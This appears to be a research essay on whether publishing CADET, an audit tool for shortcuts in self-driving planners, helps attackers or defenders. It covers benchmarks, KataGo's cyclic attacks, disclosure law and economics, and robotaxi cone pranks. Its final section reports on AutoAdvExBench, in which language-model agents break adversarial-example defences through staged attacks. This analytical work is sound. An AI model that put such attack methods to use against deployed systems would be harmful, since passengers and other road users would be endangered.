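CADET's impact statement would probably not meet the USENIX standard. It doesn't identify who could get hurt, such as a passenger in a car that brakes for no reason or a motorcyclist behind it, or weigh that harm against the benefits. It also doesn't list remaining risks, such as an outsider auditing a planner with public weights before its developers do. A reviewer who insisted on such a list might lead the researchers to change what they release, though any code they released would still run the same for everyone.

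These rules apply only to papers submitted to the six conferences, and work on driving planners often appears at computer-vision, robotics and machine-learning conferences instead. Happe and Cito also doubt that the rules will close the gap they found, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the risks. Few of the 54 papers would have met even that standard, though most predate the rules. Only 37% had a separate ethics section, and 7% weighed benefits against harms and stated a decision.

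Happe and Cito suggest that conferences should instead ask researchers what concrete steps they have taken to prevent misuse and what harm they accept. Reviewers could check some of the answers against the released files. For example, if researchers said they had removed exact object positions from a published audit, a reviewer could look for them in the results.

### Purpose as a legal test

Criminal law also has to deal with programs that can both protect and harm. A password cracker can help an administrator find weak passwords or help an intruder break in. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally and without right produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or computer systems. It excludes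 tools made or shared for other purposes, such as authorised testing or the protection of a computer system. States can opt out of much of the article.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought an exclusively criminal purpose would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every program a criminal could use, because that would have included many lawful ones.

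Germany implemented the article in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code, which covers computer programs whose purpose is to commit certain offences, without the word "primarily". Security professionals feared that the section would make their ordinary testing tools illegal. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear three complaints against the section, including one from the head of a computer security company, because the court read the section narrowly. In the court's view, the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for an offence, and if that intention is outwardly visible, so a program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. The intention can show in the program itself, or in advertising and distribution clearly aimed at illegal use. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware for a security test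 does not intend to prepare an offence and so is not liable.

Under this reading, framing has some legal weight. If a program's documentation consistently presents it as a diagnostic and its design fits that description, both are evidence of a lawful purpose. A false label would not protect a program whose design shows a criminal purpose. CADET would pass the test easily because it checks a planner that its user can already open and includes a way to mask the shortcuts it finds.

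The test protects honest toolmakers from prosecution, but it does little to protect the public from people who misuse lawful tools. Those people are responsible for their crimes, but the tools remain available. These laws may not cover the most likely misuse of a planner audit. A person who puts a mailbox beside a road does not break into a computer, and it is doubtful whether showing an object to a car's cameras counts as interfering with its data. A prosecutor would probably rely on the laws against obstructing or endangering traffic, which make no reference to how the person chose the object.

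### When attacks are legitimate

A tool defends someone against someone else, so calling it defensive assumes that the system it protects deserves protection. Albert and colleagues found this assumption in 62 of the 88 NeurIPS statements, where the writers treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system's use. The writers assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good in 38 of the 88, and rejected that view in only eight. The other 42 could not be classified either way.

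Albert and colleagues argue that attacks can be legitimate when the system itself does harm, and their main example is surveillance. Researchers have used adversarial techniques to protect people against facial and voice recognition, and a more robust recognition system would defeat that protection. Suppose an audit finds that a facial recognition system relies on the frames of people's glasses. The police force that operates the system would call the repair a defence, and a protester who wants to stay anonymous would call wearing unusual glasses a defence too. The audit result would be equally useful to both.

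By this argument, whether an attack is justified depends on what the system does and who would suffer if it failed. The argument does not justify every attack on surveillance, since unusual glasses would also help someone stalking a former partner. For cars, these considerations usually favour the defender. A resident may have good reasons to object to driverless taxis, but making one brake suddenly endangers its passengers and the people behind it, who may have no part in the dispute.

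Albert and colleagues point out that outsiders could also use attack techniques to check a system for bias, or to find out whether a company trained it on people's data without their consent. Similarly, a consumer group might place boxes beside a closed test track to see whether a company's cars stop for them. The company could regard this as an attack, although the group would be looking for the same faults as the company's own auditors. If a licence allowed only defensive use of an audit tool, it would have to specify whether that includes tests without the company's agreement. Otherwise it could exclude independent testers without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to respect a licence.

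## Does releasing a benchmark with the tool get weaknesses repaired?

Guo and colleagues call CADET defensive and also release it with a benchmark, which should lead developers to measure and repair their planners' weaknesses. Those repairs would protect even against attackers who ignore labels and licences, because the shortcuts would no longer be there to exploit.

Guo and colleagues don't explain how a benchmark leads to repairs. The usual argument is that a shared test lets people compare planners on the same weakness. Developers then compete to reduce it, and customers or regulators can demand a good result before they accept a planner. This depends on the score accurately measuring the weakness. If developers can raise the score some other way, competition will push them to do that, and customers who insist on a good score may still get a planner that is no safer.

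Researchers in driving, image classification and the game of Go have worked with public tests or published attacks for years, so there is a record of how much they have repaired.

### Driving benchmarks after nuScenes

In 2023, small networks without camera input did as well on nuScenes as full planners. This was a fault in the test, and later benchmarks changed both the data and the scoring to remove it.

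For NAVSIM, as Löwens and colleagues describe, they filtered out near-trivial scenes, using a car that simply keeps its speed to identify them. They also replaced the distance to the human driver's path with a four-second simulation, scored roughly as

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × weighted average of (time to collision, progress, comfort)

The first two terms multiply the rest, so a planner cannot make up for a crash by driving smoothly. A small network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, far below the 93.7 scored by DrivoR, a planner that uses cameras.

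Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop on 220 simulated routes, with 44 kinds of interaction with other traffic. The camera-free network that had exposed a weakness in nuScenes completes none of the routes successfully.

Developers have also improved their planners on these tests. UniAD, from 2023, completes 16.4% of the Bench2Drive routes successfully, and SimLingo, from 2025, completes 66.8%. Competition seems to raise scores, as proponents of benchmarks predict, but a higher success rate doesn't show which shortcuts a planner has stopped using.

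Löwens and colleagues used their planner, which drives from memories of the road and cannot see current traffic, to measure what the new benchmarks still miss. The planner is a version of DrivoR, and the table also includes a version with neither cameras nor memories. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories instead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
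| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

Löwens and colleagues attribute the small loss on NAVSIM partly to the car's speed and acceleration at the start of each test. If the human driver in the recording had begun to brake for a red light, those readings show the braking, and the planner only has to continue it for four seconds. The planner also drives more slowly where traffic is usually dense, so it loses some progress but avoids collisions. The result is much the same on the second version of NAVSIM, even though its traffic reacts to the car and it has a second stage that begins from a shifted position.

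The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, only 3.7 points more than the planner driving from memory. This small gap leaves developers with little reason to fix a planner that pays too little attention to traffic.

Bench2Drive is harder to pass without seeing traffic because every scenario starts from a standstill and the routes are longer. Even so, the planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes on which another vehicle merges onto a motorway, because the planner had learned always to slow down before the merge. An audit should find this kind of shortcut, but the planner gets full marks on these routes by using it.

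Longer drives alone don't solve the problem, as the small gap on HUGSIM shows. Its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes. Löwens and colleagues recommend adding road users that were not in the original recording, so that a planner has to react to them. RealEngine does this in only 21 tests, but in those tests the planner driving from memory did worse than the one with neither source of information.

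The argument's first step, comparability, can fail even when researchers use the same recordings. On nuScenes, Look compared UniAD's planner with a textbook planner, using two common ways of counting collisions. The textbook planner collided less often than UniAD's under the stricter method (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often under the coarser one, which UniAD's developers had introduced (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the textbook planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car stood still and the coarser method put the car's outline in the wrong place. A customer who asked only for a "nuScenes collision rate" could therefore choose either planner, depending on which method was used.

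Researchers also still use the old test despite criticism. CADET's audit of a real planner and the main experiments on CausalVAD, both from 2026, use nuScenes.

### What retraining repaired in CausalVAD

CausalVAD is a direct attempt to remove shortcuts from a planner. Tang and colleagues ran the planner VAD over its training recordings, collected its internal records of objects, road markings and other road users, and sorted them into 19 typical contexts. They then added modules to VAD that estimate how much of each record the context alone would predict, and subtract that part before the planner uses the record. This should help the planner separate a braking car from the intersection where it brakes. They trained the whole planner again from scratch with the modules in place.

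Compared with VAD-Tiny, the smaller version of VAD, the average error on nuScenes fell from 0.74 m to 0.54 m and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. Tang and colleagues also tested the planner with a false speed reading, the same kind of test that had exposed a weakness in VAD in 2023.

| Speed reading | VAD-Tiny, error (m) | CausalVAD, error (m) | VAD-Tiny, collisions (%) | CausalVAD, collisions (%) |
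|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Halved | 3.80 | 2.84 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Set to zero | 6.94 | 4.80 | 4.02 | 1.20 |
| Set to 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 | 11.62 | 5.19 |

CausalVAD does better in every row, but it still depends heavily on the speed reading. Setting the reading to zero multiplies its error by about nine, almost the same factor as for VAD-Tiny. The retraining reduced the damage from an absurd reading much more than the ordinary dependence on the reading.

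This is some evidence for the benchmark argument, since a published test of one shortcut gave later researchers a way to measure their repair. CausalVAD also did better than VAD-Tiny outside nuScenes, scoring 87.2 to VAD-Tiny's 80.5 on NAVSIM, with a success rate of 19.4% compared with 14.2% on Bench2Drive. Some of the improvement evidently carries over to other tests, although the planner still fails about four out of five Bench2Drive routes.

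However, a passer-by can hardly exploit the speed-reading shortcut. Tang and colleagues tested CausalVAD's robustness on turns, with false speed readings and in other simulators. None of these tests measures whether CausalVAD still slows at an empty intersection or reacts to an object beside the road. Running CADET on VAD before and after the retraining would be a good way to find out, but Guo and colleagues treat CausalVAD only as a complementary method.

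### Image classifiers under a fixed attack

Image classifier researchers have competed on robustness for longer and under stricter rules. They used to test their defences with attacks they chose themselves, and many defences failed as soon as someone tried a stronger attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack as its standard test. Its best-known category uses small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and lets the attacks change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

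An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of these photographs correctly, but almost none after AutoAttack has altered them. The best entry on the leaderboard labelled about 66% of the altered photographs correctly in late 2020 and about 74% in 2024. Developers therefore reduced a weakness that everyone measured the same way, but only by about eight points in four years, and largely by using bigger networks and more training images.

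As with any adversarial training, the repair covers only the changes that the rules allow. A carmaker's detector could do well under those rules, and a sticker on a sign could still confuse it.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go is a better test of what happens after a repair, because researchers kept attacking the repaired system. That system, KataGo, is a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, and KataGo is superhuman above about 64 visits per move.

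In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In 2022, researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo detects the danger too late. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this cyclic attack won more than 97% of games. It also worked against other superhuman programs, and an amateur player learned to use it.

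KataGo's developer responded within months. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. They then tested the networks against a newly trained one.

| KataGo network | Defence | Wins by an adversary trained later |
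|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The adversaries differed too, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that the extra practice made KataGo weaker. Tseng and colleagues think the practice made attacks harder and may have narrowed their range. But a benchmark that contained only the original adversary would have shown the weakness as repaired, even though a new adversary could still win more than half its games against KataGo searching 1,000 times more than superhuman play requires.

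One of the new attacks, the "gift attack", did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from capturing back. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. For nine rounds, they trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that adversary. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits with yet another form of the cyclic attack.

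In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why examples of one attack give little protection against the next. The rings of stones involved can differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in what lies inside them and in many other ways, so there are a huge number of combinations. Such rings seldom come up when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about other fights does not carry over well. This leaves many flaws, and an adversary that finds one or two does not need to find the rest.

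A planner's shortcuts could behave the same way. If a developer retrains a planner on scenes where the car passes mailboxes without braking, it may stop braking for those mailboxes but still brake for a parcel locker, or for a mailbox on the other side of the road. Nobody has tested this for the shortcuts that CADET flags. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be the easier case, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and a robust player does not have to give up ordinary playing strength. Planner developers have to prevent needless braking without making the car slower to brake for real hazards.

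A different network design has helped somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) combines KataGo's usual type of network with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reports that the cyclic adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that adversary was already known, and cyclic attacks also beat a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built entirely on a transformer.

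It is unclear how vulnerable the current KataGo is to the cyclic attack. KataGo's training site announced the first official release with transformer networks in July 2026, and the main training run began to switch to them in August. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient, but its updates for 2025 and 2026 do not mention the attack. Its ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, which seldom bring out this weakness, so the top-rated network could still lose to an amateur who knows the attack.

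Nearly four years after the first repair, a top professional still regards the weakness as open. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, discussed it in a livestream in August. Ke said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they had no idea of the game, and can even win after giving the program a head start of nine stones. His casual remark is weak evidence about KataGo's latest version, because he provided no game records and didn't name a current network.

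### CADET's three metrics

Guo and colleagues built three metrics into CADET's benchmark. The stability index measures how much the plan changes when something irrelevant changes. The response index measures whether the plan changes correctly when something relevant changes, such as the car ahead braking. The consistency score measures whether the plan stays the same when only the style of the scene changes, such as from day to night.

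response = share of cases in which the plan moves in the expected direction

consistency = 1 − average distance between the plans before and after the style change

Using several metrics is sensible, because a planner that ignores everything would be perfectly stable but never respond. But the response index counts only the direction of a change, so a planner that slows by 1 km/h for a braking car gets the same credit as one that stops in time. It could count even the slowdowns of less than 2 km/h in *ReactBench-AD* as correct responses.

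The consistency score was at least 0.99 in all the tests on SpurGen, so it did not separate good repairs from bad ones. It may also penalise sensible behaviour, because a planner that is more careful around pedestrians at night, as the stand-in planner is, scores lower.

### A stability test that a repair cannot fail

The stability index is the metric closest to the misuse problem, since an attacker would use an irrelevant object to change the plan. Its original version deletes all objects with a low physics prior, and a mask that has already removed them gets a perfect score because there is nothing left to delete.

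Let Q be all the objects in a scene and L those with a low prior. Suppose the repair is a mask that removes every object in L. The repaired plan is then f(Q without L). The test deletes L and computes the plan again, but L is already gone, so the second plan is also f(Q without L):

stability = 1 − distance between two identical plans = 1 − 0 = 1

The result is exactly 1.00 for any planner, even one that brakes for every mailbox. Guo and colleagues got this score on all four versions of their stand-in planner, so they added two tests that choose objects without using the prior. One is the insertion test, and the other deletes stationary objects that are well clear of the car's path according to SpurGen's own data.

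| Objects masked | Share masked | Stability: low-prior objects deleted | Stability: known irrelevant objects deleted | Stability: new object inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| All with a low prior | 67% | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Those flagged by CADET | 13% | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

The new tests remove the guaranteed perfect score but don't change the ranking, even though the planner had never relied on 72% of the objects that the top-ranked mask hides. Even when Guo and colleagues masked 13% of the objects at random, stability in the insertion test rose from 0.82 to 0.88.

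A developer who competed on stability alone would therefore mask as many objects as possible. On SpurGen, the response index doesn't prevent this, because masking all low-prior objects leaves the index unchanged. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that readers must also consider the share of objects masked and how accurately the method identifies shortcuts. The share masked is easy to report for any planner, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the true shortcuts, which is possible in SpurGen but not on a real road.

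Guo and colleagues had only the original stability test for SparseDrive. CADET's masking raised the score from 0.887 to 0.896, and they describe such scores as an upper bound on the true effect. By the derivation above, anyone could mask every object with a low prior and raise the score to 1.00 without auditing the planner, but that mask would also hide a child standing on the pavement.

The problem arises only with masks that select objects the same way the test does. A retrained planner that still receives every object can't score well automatically, because deleting the low-prior objects changes its input. The benchmark could reasonably rank retrained and masked planners separately. Keeping some test scenes secret would make it harder to tune a mask to them, but the derivation would still hold, because it applies to every scene.

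### What SpurGen can do for a real planner

SpurGen contains lists of objects instead of camera images, so a carmaker cannot simply run its own end-to-end planner on it and get a score. Researchers can use it to compare auditing methods, though. If another group proposes a different way to find shortcuts, researchers can run both methods on the same 400 scenes and check the results against the planted shortcuts to see which method is right more often.

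SpurGen scores the auditing tool rather than any car. This is useful because a developer should know whether an audit works before relying on it, but it supports repairs only indirectly, by improving the tool that finds what to repair.

Only the benchmark's nuScenes audit applies to real planners, and it has one entry, SparseDrive. Comparing a second planner with SparseDrive would take some care. The physics prior includes the confidence of the planner's own detector, so a planner with a less confident detector would get lower priors and more flags, even if it relied on the same objects to the same extent. Using the same object positions and confidences for all planners would avoid this. For the stability test, someone could add a parked car or a traffic cone to the camera images, well off the road. The object's position would already be known, so the test would need no further labels.

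Developers would also need a reason to take part. Masking SparseDrive's flagged objects slightly increased its error on the usual nuScenes measure, so a team competing on that measure has a small incentive not to apply CADET's repair. Only a ranking that includes reliance on shortcuts, or a customer who asks for that reliance to be measured, would reverse the incentive. The customer would depend on the developer to run the audit, since CADET needs white-box access.

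Finally, other people have to be able to get the benchmark. Guo and colleagues write that they release the code, the benchmark and the audit tool, but their paper gives no address for any of them. Löwens and colleagues print the address of their code in their abstract. Guo and colleagues report only their own results on CADET's benchmark, so the comparison and competition that should lead to repairs have yet to begin.

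## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Some people may use a published audit tool to cause failures rather than prevent them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It was written after a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders need to study an attack to stop it, and that secrecy does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments rest on facts about software that may not hold for AI.

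### The factors

Publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes add that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and ask which decision researchers would want the whole field to make.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow research, how much skill and equipment they need beyond the paper, and how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used for attack. For example, an attacker can learn what to avoid from a description of a detection system. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends that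 zone to people with less skill.

The same considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem or be unable to use the details. The answer also depends on how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication.

Finally, publication helps defenders only if there is a defence that works and is practical to adopt. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

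The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the general benefits of open science, so a publication that does badly on these factors may still be worthwhile.

### What disclosure did in software

Most of the factors favor publishing software flaws. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it. Attackers may also find a flaw on their own, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reasonable case for publishing flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

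Evidence from actual disclosures is mixed. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that public disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examines their 2001–2003 data. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly known flaws than privately reported ones, possibly because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blog post concludes that patches took about 35% longer for private reports, though it calls the model's quality very poor.

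That conclusion probably has the direction wrong. The model estimates how likely a patch is to appear on a given day, so a higher value means a shorter wait. In the printed output, private reporting raises the value by about 35% for an average flaw. Greater severity also raises it, as expected if vendors fix dangerous flaws first. On this reading, the reanalysis agrees with the raw figures and does not support the belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster.

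The evidence on attacks is clearer. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare security flaws announced publicly right away with flaws first reported privately. After an immediate public announcement, the first attack tended to come earlier, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was stronger when many flaws were announced around the same time, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

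However, attacks on the fully announced flaws also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that the announcement sped up countermeasures as well, since attackers move on when an attack stops working. They do not conclude that discreet reporting is better. Their data can't fully settle the matter, because the flaws people announce at once may differ from those they report quietly, and an alert doesn't always mean an attack succeeded.

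In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched download records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. They found 18 from 2008 to 2011. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study has no comparison group and includes only flaws that attackers had already exploited. Still, it fits the idea of a Goldilocks zone, because a few capable attackers had the knowledge beforehand and many more could use it once it was public.

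A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Let a be the number of attacks per month after publication and b the number while the flaw is secret. Let T₁ be the months until defenders have repaired the flaw if someone publishes it, and T₂ the months if nobody does. Publication reduces the total number of attacks if

a × T₁ < b × T₂

If publication triples the rate of attacks, it helps defenders only if it also cuts repair time to less than a third of what it was. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

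The balance may have changed since these studies. According to figures from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, cited by the security company DeepStrike, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. Mandiant's 2026 estimate is minus seven days, so attackers now often start before a patch exists. If attackers find flaws this quickly on their own, publication helps them less, but defenders also have less time to respond.

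### What people already do to robotaxis

Activists found a way to stop robotaxis without an audit. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group opposed to the expansion of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, published a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a car. Mission Local watched the group stop a car from each company within 45 minutes. By August, the group had done this dozens of times, and LAist reported that a car would not move until someone removed the cone. KQED noted that neither company explained to reporters why a cone had this effect.

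A person can also stop the car by standing in front of it. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who did this while one of them asked the passenger for her number. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and threatened the three people inside for about six minutes. The car drove off only when he had moved far enough away, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), which relies on reporting by The New York Times.

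In the most persistent case, in Denver in the autumn of 2026, a man repeatedly pulled up in front of Waymos in his own car, put traffic cones around them so they could not leave, and threw eggs at them. Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him, according to *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that in late November the district attorney's office was not pressing charges because it had found no damage, but was still collecting evidence.

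Some attacks on robotaxis do not involve the planner. Fortune (2025) reported that people set fire to several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and that the company withdrew its cars from the city centre.

An audit would add almost nothing for someone who wants to stop a driverless taxi on a city street and is willing to stand next to it. They can put a cone or a person in its way, and the car is right to stop for either, so this doesn't rely on a shortcut. But an audit might reveal an object that, left beside a fast road, stops cars after the person who put it there has gone. None of the reported cases involved such an object. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a car that brakes for a planted object would look much like a car that hesitates for no reason, and a newspaper would have little to report.

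The cones also show that a weakness can remain unfixed long after it becomes public. More than three years after the San Francisco video, cones still hold a Waymo in place, although the Denver man put them around the cars instead of on the bonnet. Companies have responded partly by sending staff, who could reach a stopped car within about ten minutes, activists told Mission Local in 2023. This limits delays, whatever their cause, but doesn't protect a driver who rear-ends a car that brakes suddenly.

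### Why a planner takes longer to repair

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, mainly because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In their example, a gang imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Employees recognise colleagues by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases.

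This argument applies only partly to planners. A shortcut is in software, and the company that runs a fleet can send a new version to every car. The hard part is producing a version that no longer has the shortcut and is still safe.

| Step | Software flaw | Planner shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Often a few lines of code | Training data in which a cue and an action coincide |
| Make the repair | Change those lines | Collect or generate scenes that separate the two, then retrain |
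| Check the repair | Test that part of the program and what depends on it | Test the whole planner again, including its response to real hazards |
| Deliver it | Automatic update | Update to every car in the fleet |
| What may remain | Usually nothing of the same flaw | Reliance on similar cues |

Checking a retrained planner takes a long time because retraining changes parameters that the planner uses in every situation. A planner that has learned to ignore mailboxes may also have become slower to react to a child standing next to one. The old test results no longer apply, and a company would need many simulated and real drives to replace them.

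A repair for excessive caution can leave a car not cautious enough. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the cones at a construction site on Highway 101 near San Francisco and then sped up, the passenger told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). A company that made its cars less cautious around cones to frustrate pranksters would risk more such incidents. Most of PlanFuzz's findings were hard to fix for the same reason, and KataGo's developer found that a repair against one attack left the program open to another.

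If retraining and checking the planner takes a year whether or not the public knows about the shortcut, T₁ equals T₂, and publication only gives attackers more time to use it. For a shortcut that no attacker knows about, b is zero, so publication can only increase the number of attacks.

But a shortcut also causes accidents without any attacker, which most security flaws do not. Shevlane and Dafoe set unintended harm aside in their main framework, although they suggest in an appendix that similar considerations apply. Let n be the harm per month from chance encounters, and measure a and b as harm as well. Publication then reduces the total if

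(a + n) × T₁ < (b + n) × T₂

Suppose that chance encounters with a shortcut cause one unit of harm a month, and that attacks begin only after publication and add half a unit a month. If the developer takes twelve months to repair an unpublished shortcut, the total harm is 12 units. Publication reduces the total to 9 if it brings the repair forward to six months, but raises it to 13.5 if the repair still takes nine. No one has measured these quantities for a planner, but the example shows that publication has to make the developer act much sooner to be worthwhile, and that it's easier to justify for shortcuts that already cause accidents.

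### A method, a research planner and a fleet

The answer also depends on whether someone publishes a paper that explains how to audit a planner or a list of the objects that make one company's cars brake.

| Factor | General method | Findings on an open research planner | Findings on a deployed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it without publication? | Mostly, because similar methods are public | Yes, by auditing the public weights | Only by trying objects on the road or gaining access to the planner |
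| What would they need to use it? | Access to a planner's internals | Cars that react as the research planner does | An object and a place to put it |
| Who could act on it as a defender? | Any planner developer | Researchers and companies that reuse the planner | The company that runs the fleet |
| How would a repair reach users? | It depends on the planner | Each user has to replace their own copy | Through one central update |

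A general method such as CADET's probably helps defenders more. It needs white-box access, so most people who can use it directly can also make repairs. Large companies may already have something similar, but smaller ones may not. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the excuse that comparable methods are already public, but the case for publishing still holds. If the whole field kept its audit methods secret, every developer would have to invent its own, and regulators and independent researchers would have trouble judging the quality of a company's audit.

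For a planner with public weights, such as SparseDrive, withholding the findings protects little, because anyone with a suitable graphics card can repeat the audit. Publishing them endangers passengers directly only if a company has built its own system on that planner. In that case, the researchers who released the planner can publish a repaired version, but they cannot replace the copies that others have downloaded and altered, and may not know who has them.

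Detailed findings about a named fleet are the most dangerous to publish before a repair. If they include which object works and where to put it, a reader needs no technical skill to use them, so publication would enable nearly everyone with a motive to attack. The company needs the details, but it can get them privately, and it already has them if it carried out the audit itself. Other companies learn little, because a shortcut in one planner may not exist in another.

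Publicity could still put pressure on a company that knows about a shortcut and does nothing. It would be enough to announce that the company's cars brake for harmless roadside objects, how often they do so and whether the company has repaired the fault. Passengers and regulators could act on this information, and an attacker would still have to find out which object to use. But some attackers would start looking, because they would learn from the announcement that such an object exists.

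### What capable agents change

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, people had to do most of the work of turning a paper into a working attack. AI agents, language models that can write and run programs on their own, can now do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents can break defences that protect image classifiers against adversarial examples.

The researchers collected 51 implementations of defences from published research code. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones, but most of the code from those no longer ran. They also included 24 defences from a self-study course, which contain the same kinds of ideas in short, clear programs. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images so that the defended classifier gets them wrong, without changing any pixel by more than a set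 limit. The agent succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

The agent works in four stages, as a human expert would. It gets the defence to run, rewrites it so that gradients can pass through it, tries a single-step attack, and then extends the attack to many steps. The last stage is the same projected gradient descent that developers use in adversarial training. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so most failures came from unwieldy code rather than the attack itself. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

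The table combines these results with those in the final version of the paper, from July 2025.

| Agent | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The models' attempts were cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version. Carlini and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, so their results are better read as a minimum for current agents than as an estimate. *Claudini* (March 2026) supports this reading, reporting that an agent devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

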